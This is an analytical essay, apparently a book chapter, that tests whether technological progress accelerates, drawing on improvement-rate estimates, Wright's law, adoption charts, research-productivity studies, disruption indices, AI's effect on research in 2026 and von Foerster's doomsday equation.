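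Performance records like these exist for technologies that account for less than 15 percent of US patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) used patents to estimate improvement rates for the rest. They sorted about five million patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technologies and calculated how central each technology's patents were in the citation network. A central patent lies on many of the paths that connect earlier inventions to later ones. Among 30 technologies with known improvement rates, those with more central patents tended to improve faster, so they fitted an equation to those 30 and used it to estimate rates for all 1,757.

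The estimates range from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for software that manages computer networks. The top estimate is doubtful because it is more than three times the fastest rate in Magee's list of 28, and hardly anyone has measured software performance directly. The method gives each technology a single rate for the whole period, so it cannot detect acceleration.

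### Do the rates change?

We can test whether a technology's rate of progress changes by checking how well its past rate predicts its later progress. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, crude oil and American corn. From every possible starting year, they projected the average change in cost over the previous five years up to twenty years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

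Their model treats cost as a random walk with a steady drift:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the technology's usual yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and the shock is random. Because the shocks accumulate, forecasts are less accurate further into the future. If μ stays constant, the average squared error after τ years should grow roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the error in estimating μ.

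The actual errors grew in this way, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. The forecasts also improved with more past data, up to sixteen years. If rates had been changing quickly, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

The direction of the errors matters even more, because accelerating progress would make cost forecasts based on past rates consistently too high. Suppose a technology's cost is falling by 10 percent a year and this percentage doubles every decade, as the strong reading of Kurzweil's claim requires. A forecast based on the previous five years would put the cost in twenty years at 18 percent of its present level. The actual figure would be 1.3 percent, making the forecast fourteen times too high. Errors that large, repeated in the same direction across dozens of technologies, would be obvious. Farmer and Lafond instead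 found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years.

This is strong evidence against a ten-year doubling of growth rates, but not against slower acceleration. If the growth rate doubled every 57 years, as on Kurzweil's curve for computers, the same twenty-year forecast would be too high by less than 40 percent, an error that could easily go unnoticed. Many of the records cover only 15 or 20 years, and those for chemicals stop in the early 1970s. Farmer and Lafond note that computers improved faster than exponentially over longer periods, and suggest that constant rates may be a good approximation only for fifty years or less.

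The records give little support to the idea that technologies everywhere are about to reach the flat part of an S-curve. Singh and colleagues point out that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves, and that a plateau at one company or in one component often does not extend to the whole technology.

### Wright's law and apparent acceleration

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that costs depend on experience instead of time. Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit is

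cost = B × x^(−w)

where x is the total number of units ever made, B is a constant and w measures how quickly producers learn. If w is 0.32, for example, every doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent.

If total production grows exponentially at a rate g, costs fall exponentially at a rate m = w × g. Wright's law then looks like a generalized Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage a year. Nagy and colleagues tested both laws and several others by forecasting from past data. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. With either law, a typical twenty-year forecast was wrong by roughly a factor of three. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually err in the same direction.

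Under the equation m = w × g, faster growth in production could explain some apparent acceleration. With w at 0.32, costs fall by 3.2 percent a year if total production grows by 10 percent a year, and by 12.8 percent if it grows by 40 percent. A subsidy or a war could raise production growth that much without engineers learning more from each unit they build.

Under Wright's law, the strong reading of Kurzweil's claim would require the growth rate of production to double every decade. If production grew at a continuously compounded rate of 10 percent a year in the first decade, then 20, 40 and 80 percent in the next three, total production would multiply by more than three million in forty years. That is conceivable for transistors but not for cars or power stations.

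New products also tend to look as though they are improving faster than old ones. Suppose costs fall by 20 percent each time a factory's total production doubles. If the factory makes the same number of units every year, the first doubling takes one year, the next takes two, and the one after that takes four, so costs fall more and more slowly. Solar power shows some of this slowdown. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of solar modules fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, but by only about 10 percent a year after 1980, which implies a fall of about 19 percent a year before then.

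It is hard to tell whether experience causes costs to fall, because cheaper products also sell better and so raise production. Wartime is a cleaner test because governments order weapons for reasons other than price. Singh and colleagues cite research on military products in the Second World War, which found that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs. If so, Wright's law can explain only part of any acceleration.

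### Faster rates in newer technologies

Progress as a whole could accelerate even if each technology improved at a constant rate, as long as new technologies improved faster than old ones. Lienhard (1979) argued in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* that this had happened.

John Lienhard, a mechanical engineer, asked how much each of fourteen technologies improved in thirty years, roughly an engineer's working life. He chose measures that people had strong reasons to improve and excluded size for its own sake, such as the height of buildings.

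| Technology and measure | Period | Improvement in 30 years | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of mechanical clocks | 1400–1920 | 1.95-fold | 31 |
| Efficiency of steam power | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold | 23 |
| Speed of land transport | 1803–1965 | 1.86-fold | 34 |
| Light per watt from incandescent bulbs | 1880–1960 | 6.4-fold | 11 |
| Speed of air transport | 1884–1967 | 10-fold | 9 |
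| Height of liquid-fuelled rockets | 1926–1957 | 807-fold | 3 |
| Computer speed, in bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | trillion-fold | 0.8 |

Lienhard concluded that each technology improves at a constant percentage rate until something replaces it or it nears a natural limit. Steam engines stopped improving exponentially after about 1850, as they approached the limits set by materials and thermodynamics. Land vehicles kept improving at the same rate even after aircraft overtook them.

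The rate at which new technologies improved, however, rose sharply. Technologies invented before the 1830s roughly doubled in quality over a working lifetime. For later ones, Lienhard found that the time needed for a given improvement shrank exponentially with the date of invention. His formula implies that the rate of improvement of new technologies doubled about every 25 years. He attributed the change to technology beginning to "breed more technology" and connected it with the rise of industrial research laboratories.

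This comes closest to the strong reading of all the evidence on technologies other than computing, because the percentage rates themselves grow exponentially. But doubling every 25 years multiplies the rate by only 16 over a century, compared with about 1,000 if it doubled every decade.

Lienhard's formula also fails for several technologies outside his sample. It implies that a technology from 1958, when solar cells first had a practical use, should double in quality about every ten months, but solar modules have taken about seven years to halve in price. Nuclear electricity, from the same decade, became more expensive. Industrial stereolithography, a form of 3D printing from the mid-1980s, should have doubled in performance every four or five months, but in Magee's figures it took nearly two years.

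Integrated circuits, which date from about the same time as solar cells, do fit the formula. The kind of technology therefore seems to matter at least as much as its date. Only four of Lienhard's fourteen examples began before 1832, and the two newest are electronic, so his trend may partly reflect the arrival of electronics. The measure matters too. Lienhard found that raw computer speed doubled every nine months, whereas Nordhaus found that speed per dollar took almost two years to double over roughly the same period.

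### Eight centuries of small arms

Weapons offer a longer record of one kind of technology. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Alexander Kott and two colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory examined more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. No single property of these weapons improved smoothly. The energy of a projectile, for instance, rose and fell over the centuries. The team therefore combined four properties into an index proportional to

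V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

where V is the projectile's speed, D its effective range, M its mass and R the rate of fire. By this formula, an M27 rifle of 2008 scores about a thousand times as high as a Brown Bess musket of 1722. The longer range alone accounts for a factor of more than 100.

On the curve that Kott's team preferred, the growth rate of the index rises by the same amount every year. The index's doubling time falls from 91 years in 1400 to 30 years in 1800 and 23 years in 2000. This is faster than exponential growth, but the growth rate itself took four centuries, from 1600 to 2000, to double. In 2000 it was about 3 percent a year, less than half of what the weaker reading of Kurzweil's claim requires.

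The index should be read with caution because the team chose its exponents to make the historical trend as smooth as possible. They acknowledge that a higher score does not necessarily mean a better weapon. Still, they chose new exponents for each of the five growth curves they tried, so the comparison was fair to the plain exponential, which fitted worst.

The curve that fitted best was a pair of exponentials with a break in 1832. The team passed over it for a simpler curve that did better in a test of forecasts. They took 1832 from Lienhard's paper instead of letting the data choose it, so the break does not independently confirm his date. The date is still plausible for guns because the percussion cap and the Minié ball came into use at about that time. The study shows that acceleration can occur well outside computing, but it covers only Western infantry weapons, so it cannot give a rate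 for technology in general.

### How quickly Americans adopt inventions

Kurzweil often uses a different kind of evidence, a chart of how many years passed before a quarter of Americans used each invention. It gives 35 years for the telephone, 31 for radio, 26 for television, 16 for the personal computer, 13 for the mobile phone and seven for the Web. The Economist redrew the chart in 2014, and *Chart of the Week* (DeSilver, 2014) republished it for the Pew Research Center as evidence of an ever-accelerating rate of adoption.

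In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) said the chart showed that the "basic paradigm shift rate" was accelerating. He meant the rate at which people introduce new methods and adopt new technologies.

Taken at face value, the chart shows adoption times falling fivefold between the telephone of 1876 and the Web of 1991, or halving about every fifty years. (In the talk, Kurzweil said the telephone took half a century, which would make the halving time about forty years.) But adoption times fell faster toward the end, halving in about thirteen years between the personal computer of 1975 and the Web, which is close to Kurzweil's decade.

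Generative AI seems to continue this recent trend. The Pew Research Center found that 23 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT by February 2024 and 34 percent by early 2025, so the share passed a quarter about a year and a half after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. If adoption times had halved every decade after the Web, this would have taken about ten months. The actual time implies that they halved every fourteen years, which is far closer to Kurzweil's claim than any rate in the records of cost and performance.

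### When the clock starts

These results depend heavily on the starting dates. Kurzweil's chart starts radio in 1897, when it was a wireless telegraph, and television in 1926, when it was an experiment. The adoption time for radio therefore includes years when there were no broadcasts for Americans to listen to.

In *The Internet as Hyperbole*, Gisle Hannemyr instead counted from the year each technology settled into the form the public came to know. This was 1878 for the telephone, when the first switchboard for ordinary calls opened; 1920 for radio, when the first commercial station went on air; 1945 for television, when wartime restrictions ended; and 1989 for the internet, when the first commercial service providers appeared. Hannemyr estimated the number of American users from household surveys.

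Based on these dates, the telephone took about 43 years to reach 50 million Americans, while radio, television and the internet each took less than ten. Dividing Hannemyr's figures by the US population of the time gives estimates comparable with Kurzweil's.

| Technology | Kurzweil's start | Years to a quarter of Americans | Hannemyr's start | Years to a quarter of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
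| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 1878 | about 32 |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 | 1920 | about 7 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 | 1945 | about 7 |
| Web or internet | 1991 | 7 | 1989 | about 9 |

By Hannemyr's dates, adoption did not speed up between 1920 and 1989. The internet spread slightly more slowly than radio, even though the method probably overstates the internet's speed by counting everyone in a connected household as a user.

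Hannemyr also traced a popular claim that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the internet only four. The claim came from a 1997 Morgan Stanley report, and a US Department of Commerce report spread it the following year. The original graph implied that only 28 percent of Americans used radio in 1960, which contradicted every other statistic Hannemyr could find. Politicians and academics repeated the numbers anyway, sometimes applying them to Asia or to the whole world.

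Generative AI also has more than one possible start date. The release of ChatGPT is a reasonable start under Hannemyr's rule. On Kurzweil's chart, earlier technologies start at or near their invention, and the corresponding date for ChatGPT might be 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind it. Counting from 2017, generative AI took seven years to reach a quarter of Americans, the same time as the Web.

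| Comparison | Fall in adoption time | Years per halving |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone (1876) to Web (1991) | 35 to 7 years | 50 |
| Personal computer (1975) to Web (1991) | 16 to 7 years | 13 |
| Web (1991) to ChatGPT (2022) | 7 to 1.5 years | 14 |
| Web (1991) to transformer (2017) | none | no halving |
| Telephone (1876) to transformer (2017) | 35 to 7 years | 61 |
| Broadcast radio (1920) to ChatGPT (2022) | 7 to 1.5 years | 46 |

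Only the comparisons that begin with the personal computer or the Web and end with the most favourable dates come close to a decade. Over a century or more, consistent starting rules give halving times of about thirty to sixty years. (The thirty comes from comparing Hannemyr's telephone of 1878 with ChatGPT.)

### Building on existing networks

The telephone spread slowly partly because every home had to be wired. The World Economic Forum (2018) notes that connecting the last homes was especially difficult and expensive, and that landlines did not reach 80 percent of American households until the 1960s. Radio spread much faster, partly because it needed no wires, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025*.

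Later inventions could build on earlier ones. The internet reached homes over telephone lines, and it gained some of its users all at once when existing online services connected to it. Hannemyr reports that CompuServe, America Online and Prodigy, with about eight million subscribers between them, did so in 1994 and 1995. ChatGPT was even easier to start using, since anyone with a phone or a computer could open it in a browser for free.

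A supporter of Kurzweil could fairly reply that progress accelerates because each technology prepares the way for the next. But this means that adoption speed depends on what is already in place, which makes it a poor measure of technical progress in general. An app can reach a hundred million phones in weeks, whereas a new heating system needs an installer to visit every house.

New technologies that require people to replace equipment can still spread as slowly as earlier ones did. Writing for Your Life's *Technological acceleration* describes a "10/10 rule" for mass media, in which a new platform takes a decade to build and another decade to find a large audience. Colour television took ten years to become mainstream, and high-definition television took just as long four decades later.

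The choice of threshold can also change how technologies rank by speed of adoption. According to Caslon Analytics' *Communication Statistics*, the telephone took 63 years to reach 70 percent of American households, the mobile phone took 20, and AM radio took 15. At that threshold, the mobile phone spread more slowly than AM radio, a technology from sixty years earlier.

### Arrival and depth of use around the world

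Studies of many countries avoid some of the problems of a chart with six inventions. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse* updates this work with 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy technologies, in 139 countries. It finds that the average lag is 41 years and that lags have declined.

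*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) measured how quickly countries that lagged in using a technology caught up with the leaders. The lagging countries caught up three times as fast in technologies developed since 1925 as in older ones. If a typical technology in the newer group is 50 to 100 years younger than one in the older group, the speed of catching up doubled every 32 to 63 years. That is similar to the long-run halving times for American adoption.

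These studies also separate when a technology arrives from how much it is used. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) uses two numbers for each country and technology, one that shifts the adoption curve earlier or later and one that shifts it up or down. A country may get its first mobile phones soon after their invention and still have few of them decades later. *How do new technologies diffuse* finds that developing economies use new technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones.

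Kurzweil's chart records only whether people use a technology, not how much. The ChatGPT figures set an even lower bar, because the Pew survey counts anyone who has ever tried the chatbot, while a household that got a telephone in 1910 paid for it every month. Comin and colleagues found that technologies no longer follow the familiar S-curve once the measure includes how much people use them. People can keep increasing their use of a technology long after nearly everyone has it, so the very short time it takes to reach the first quarter of the population may cover only a small part of its spread.

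## Research effort, patents and papers

A technology can improve at a steady rate because each advance makes the next one easier, or because companies hire more and more researchers as advances get harder. Records of cost and performance look the same in both cases, but only the first fits Kurzweil's theory that progress feeds itself. Testing the theory therefore requires measuring research effort as well as results.

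### Eighteen times the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity in several fields. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, and calculates that number by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men. This converts spending on laboratories and materials into an equivalent number of people, and gives less talented researchers a smaller weight because they earn less. Research productivity would stay level if a constant number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate.

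Their best-known result is the 18-fold rise in chip research from 1971 to 2014, which Thorstad used against Bostrom's argument. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years over that period. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and by 2014 the number of transistors would have been doubling every forty days. The factor of 18 is a middle estimate, and the estimates range from 8 to 26 depending on how much of each company's research counts as semiconductor research.

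Farming shows the same pattern at a slower pace. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. Research effort on better seeds rose much more, 6-fold for wheat and 23-fold for corn and soybeans from 1969 to 2009.

Life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years per decade, not a steady percentage, so growth rates are a poor measure of medical progress. Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs instead. Approvals in the United States showed little trend between 1970 and 2015, while the industry's research effort rose ninefold. They also compared the years of life saved from cancer with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however,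 so research in a field may get easier before it gets harder.

Kurzweil could reply that every paradigm eventually runs out, so research within one should get harder, and what matters is whether new paradigms keep arriving. Bloom and colleagues addressed this point by imagining an economy in which no product ever improves and all growth comes from new kinds of product, such as steam engines, then electric power, then semiconductors. Research productivity across that economy should hold steady, even as it falls within each line of work. In the real economy, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, because research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth slowed. Kurzweil's reply could still hold if all the additional researchers went into refining existing products while a constant number kept finding new kinds as easily as ever. Bloom and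 colleagues mention this possibility but consider it unlikely.

### What this does to the double exponential

In the growth equation dA/dt = k · N · A^φ, research productivity is k · A^(φ−1), which is constant only if φ is 1. Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology gives 1 − φ. For chips, this is 7 percent divided by 35 percent (both logarithmic rates), or 0.2, so φ is about 0.8.

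| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.8 |
| Sales of 469 public companies | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | −0.1 |
| Cotton seed | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | −1.5 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | −2.4 |
| Soybean seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | −5.3 |
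| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | −5.8 |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | −6.2 |

When Bloom and colleagues included research on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity in cotton rose slightly, which gives a φ of 1.9. Taken literally, a φ above 1 would send cotton yields to infinity, which shows how rough these estimates are for anything that grows slowly and depends on the weather.

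The exact value of φ also depends on the choice of measure. For example, counting the transistors along one edge of a chip, instead of all the transistors on it, gives a number that takes twice as long to double and a φ of 0.6. But no change of this kind can raise φ from below 1 to 1 or above, so it cannot make Kurzweil's equations hold.

With φ at 0.8, chips cannot keep improving exponentially on a fixed research effort. The equation implies that if chipmakers had stopped expanding their research in 2014, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to almost five within two decades, even without physical limits.

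Double-exponential growth would require far more research effort than exponential growth. If the growth rate of chip density doubled every decade, as the strong reading of Kurzweil's claim requires, effort would have to double every decade to raise the growth rate. It would also have to rise further to offset the decline in research productivity, which speeds up as chips improve faster. Over thirty years, effort would have to increase about 9,000-fold, compared with 18-fold in the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied.

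For technology as a whole, even the weaker reading would require research effort to grow much faster than it has. If technology is measured by the economy's productivity and φ is −2.4, growth of 7 percent a year requires research effort to grow by about 24 percent a year, doubling about every three years. Since the 1930s, research effort has doubled about every sixteen years.

### Disputes over effort and output

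*Should-Read*, a short comment from the economic research centre Equitable Growth, raises the question of why constant percentage growth should be the standard. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Each researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip as a researcher in 1971. Chips therefore pass the weaker test, in which only the yearly gain must double each decade, but fail the test of double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself must double.

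Some of the decline may come from crowding. If two laboratories race to make the same discovery, doubling the number of researchers does not double the number of ideas. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, allows for this by raising research effort to a power, λ, which is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. Setting λ to 0.75 raises φ for chips only from 0.8 to 0.85. As long as effort keeps growing and the growth rate does not rise, no positive λ can raise φ to 1.

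The choice of wages matters somewhat more. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so graduates' pay may understate how much a researcher of a given ability costs. In the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), Bloom and colleagues tried a faster-rising wage and, separately, replaced wages with national income per person. Either change raises φ for the whole economy from −2.4 to about −1.5 and leaves it at 0.8 for chips.

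Growth may also be a poor measure of ideas. A company can have as many good ideas as ever and still grow slowly because of regulation, weak competition or a recession. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how research leads to patents separately from how patents lead to growth, using confidential census records of US firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose, as did citations from other firms per research dollar and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Patents also predicted growth in sales per worker at least as well at the end of the period as at the beginning, but the growth that patents do not explain declined.

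Bloom and colleagues used data from public companies, and Fort and colleagues show why such data can mislead. Public companies' share of US patents fell from 63 to 55 percent, and patents per research dollar did decline among these companies. Fort and colleagues also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who found that average research productivity falls temporarily when research draws in more and more people from other work.

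These findings weaken the case for a decline in research productivity in companies and in the economy as a whole. They matter much less for chips and crops, where Bloom and colleagues measured output in transistors and bushels rather than sales. Nor do they show that research is self-reinforcing. Firms' patents responded most strongly to research spending in the most recent years, but even then a firm that doubled its spending got only about 40 percent more patents. One explanation Fort and colleagues offer for the missing growth is that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas, which would be another form of diminishing returns.

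### Important events per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) used a much cruder measure of research productivity than Bloom and colleagues and reached a much bleaker conclusion. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The bell-shaped curve he fitted to the results peaked in 1873. US patents per American peaked in 1916. He concluded that technology had already reached 85 percent of its economic limit and would reach 95 percent in 2038.

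Reason's *Creative Accounting* calls Huebner's list of events subjective and points out that patents per head fell by half between 1915 and 1985 but had recovered to 75 percent of their peak by 1999, which does not fit a bell curve. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* adds that changes in patent law distort the counts, but it also reports a study in which Huebner's index correlated strongly (0.865) with Charles Murray's separate inventory of human accomplishment. This suggests that historians broadly agree on which events mattered, though they may share blind spots about recent ones.

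World population is the weakest part of the calculation. Huebner acknowledges that much of its growth took place in poor countries where few people had the means to invent anything. The ratio can therefore fall even if every inventor is as productive as before. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, describes the trend as a decline in the share of people who produce innovations.

Kurzweil's claim is about total progress, not progress per person, so Huebner's data are more informative here than his conclusion. Multiplying his fitted curve by world population gives about 26 important events a year in 1900, 40 in 1970 and 36 in 2000. Doubling every decade would have produced an eightfold rise between 1970 and 2000. The list cannot entirely rule out such a rise, because a one-volume history would need a higher standard for inclusion if important events became eight times as frequent.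 But the standard for recent decades does not seem to have been strict, since space-shuttle missions have 37 separate entries.

Huebner's forecast has also aged badly. His curve has innovation per head falling below the best rate of the Dark Ages in 2024.

### Papers that make earlier work obsolete

Citations offer a way to look for paradigm shifts by a fixed rule instead of a historian's judgement. If a paper really changes the approach to a problem, later researchers should cite it and stop citing the work it built on. The CD index (for consolidation and disruption) turns this idea into a number:

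CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If ten later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and eight cite only the references, the score is (10 − 2)/20, or 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated five-year disruption scores for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average score fell steeply from 1945 to 1970 and more gently towards 2010. But science was also growing, and the *number* of highly disruptive studies stayed about the same, according to a *Nature* news story reprinted by Portside. That number is more relevant to Kurzweil's claim than the average. If breakthroughs had doubled every decade, there would have been about ninety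 times as many in 2010 as in 1945.

Park disagreed with the gloomier headlines. "We're not getting any less innovative as a species," he told AFP (2023), pointing to mRNA vaccines and the detection of gravitational waves.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) identified a problem with papers and patents that have no recorded references. These score exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites them, because B and R are both zero. A bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with this score from the original charts, although they still counted towards the averages. Most of them had no recorded references, and such entries were more common in the early years. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of these papers and 100 of these patents by hand and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of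 the patents did have references, which the databases had missed. Without the entries that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied to the critics in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They removed the papers without references from the critics' own dataset and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of that dataset was not research. It included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which can't be expected to cite earlier work.

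Nature published both sides on 12 August 2026. By then, according to the university (VUB), Holst and colleagues had chosen a milder title, in which the errors "can partially drive" the decline. The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because a change too small to see on a chart of averages can be large in percentiles. Most papers score close to zero, and Park and colleagues calculate that a rise of only 0.08 would lift a mid-ranked paper above 93 percent of the others.

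Other researchers question the index itself. Reference lists keep getting longer, which pushes scores towards zero whatever the papers contain. After correcting for this "citation inflation", Alexander Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited* (2025) defends the index, finding that the length of a paper's reference list makes no difference to the score after accounting for a "local displacement index" and a "burden factor". *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

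Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, list 105 studies, some of them on music, legal cases and visual art, and report that most point to a decline, which supports Park's side. However, three of the five authors also wrote the 2023 paper, and studies that use the same flawed measure can share its error. The critics do not claim that disruptiveness is rising. Vincent Ginis, who led the Brussels team, said that the correction does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. The dispute is over whether disruptiveness has fallen a lot, a little or not at all, and none of these would be a doubling every decade.

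### Why counting papers and patents settles little

If every paper represented the same amount of progress, the growth in papers would support Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post their work on the website arXiv, often before a journal has reviewed it. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, a doubling time of seven and a half years. This growth came before AI had much effect on how people write.

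But papers vary in how much research they contain. Jérôme Lamy, a historian at France's national research centre, told AFP that academics are "forced to slice up their papers" to lengthen their publication lists. Bloom and colleagues even count medical papers as a measure of research effort, like researchers' salaries, rather than of results. By this measure, if the number of papers doubles and the number of cures stays the same, research productivity has halved.

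Patent counts have the same weakness as a measure of progress. Companies file patents to block competitors as well as to protect inventions, and the law on what they can patent changes. In the records Fort and colleagues assembled, the total number of patents granted rose over the period, but the number of breakthrough patents surged, collapsed and then began to recover.

### What AI changed in 2026

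The next doubling of arXiv submissions took two years. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026 and attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make some parts of research faster and easier. The site's volunteer moderators were also seeing more thin, narrow papers. On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month as a stopgap, but October's total still reached about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

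In a blog post written with the help of an AI model, Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap treats real progress as a nuisance. She argues that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. That may be true of many of them, but the submission figures cannot show it, because the number of papers would also rise if researchers were only writing up minor results faster.

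Research productivity has clearly risen in mathematics, where the evidence is much better because a proof of a famous problem is hard to dismiss as padding. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it that month in his post *The Mathocalypse*. The same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Specialists had worked on both problems for years.

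Mathematics is the field where AI meets the fewest obstacles. It needs no laboratory, and software can verify a formal proof without waiting for experiments. The backlog of unsolved problems also built up over decades, so clearing it quickly does not show how fast new results will come afterwards.

Elsewhere the gains from AI look more modest. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, covered 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a forty-hour week, this would let a scientist do about a fifth more work. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the whole economy falls by about 5 percent a year, so a gain of one fifth would make up for less than four years of decline.

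Even that gain may not carry through to the end of the research process. About 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while only about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing. This suggests that some stages of experimental science are getting faster, but not yet that research productivity is rising overall.

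A general rise in research productivity could still follow, even if φ stays below 1. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by its cost, so if AI does a researcher's work for a fraction of the salary, productivity rises even when the problems are as hard as ever. The rise would last only as long as AI labour gets cheaper or better fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

The long records cannot yet show whether this has begun. Bloom and colleagues' figures end by 2015. Fort and colleagues' count of granted patents ends with applications from 2016, because the US patent office takes 2.6 years on average to grant a patent, and sometimes much longer. Most patents from 2026 applications will not appear in the counts until about 2029.

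## Economic growth and population over the long run

Research changes most people's lives only when it changes what the economy can produce, so economic records are a good place to look for accelerating progress. They also go back much further than patents or citations. They contain the best evidence that progress has sped up over thousands of years, and some of the strongest evidence that it has not kept accelerating in the last hundred.

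### What output and population can show

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces, corrected for inflation. It weights each product by its price, so an improvement in something people spend a lot on counts for more than one in something they rarely buy. Dividing GDP by population gives income per person. Economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is what remains after they subtract the growth that comes from extra labour and machines.

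For earlier periods, population is a rough substitute. Roodman (2020) explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that for most of history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep led to more people rather than richer people. In the last century or so this has reversed, and people in most of the world now have fewer children and higher living standards.

All these measures miss some progress. GDP largely leaves out free products such as search engines and online maps. Statisticians try to adjust prices for quality, but when a product is entirely new, they have no earlier price to compare. In 1900, for example, nobody could buy an antibiotic at any price. New technologies also take decades to spread, so their effects on output come late.

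### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this curve fitted them with a typical error of about 7 percent:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth, and population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

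Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at overcoming its environment. He calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, he did not really believe that population would become infinite, and used the formula to draw attention to population growth.

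The date passed last month, with about 8.3 billion people alive. But the formula looked good for a surprisingly long time.

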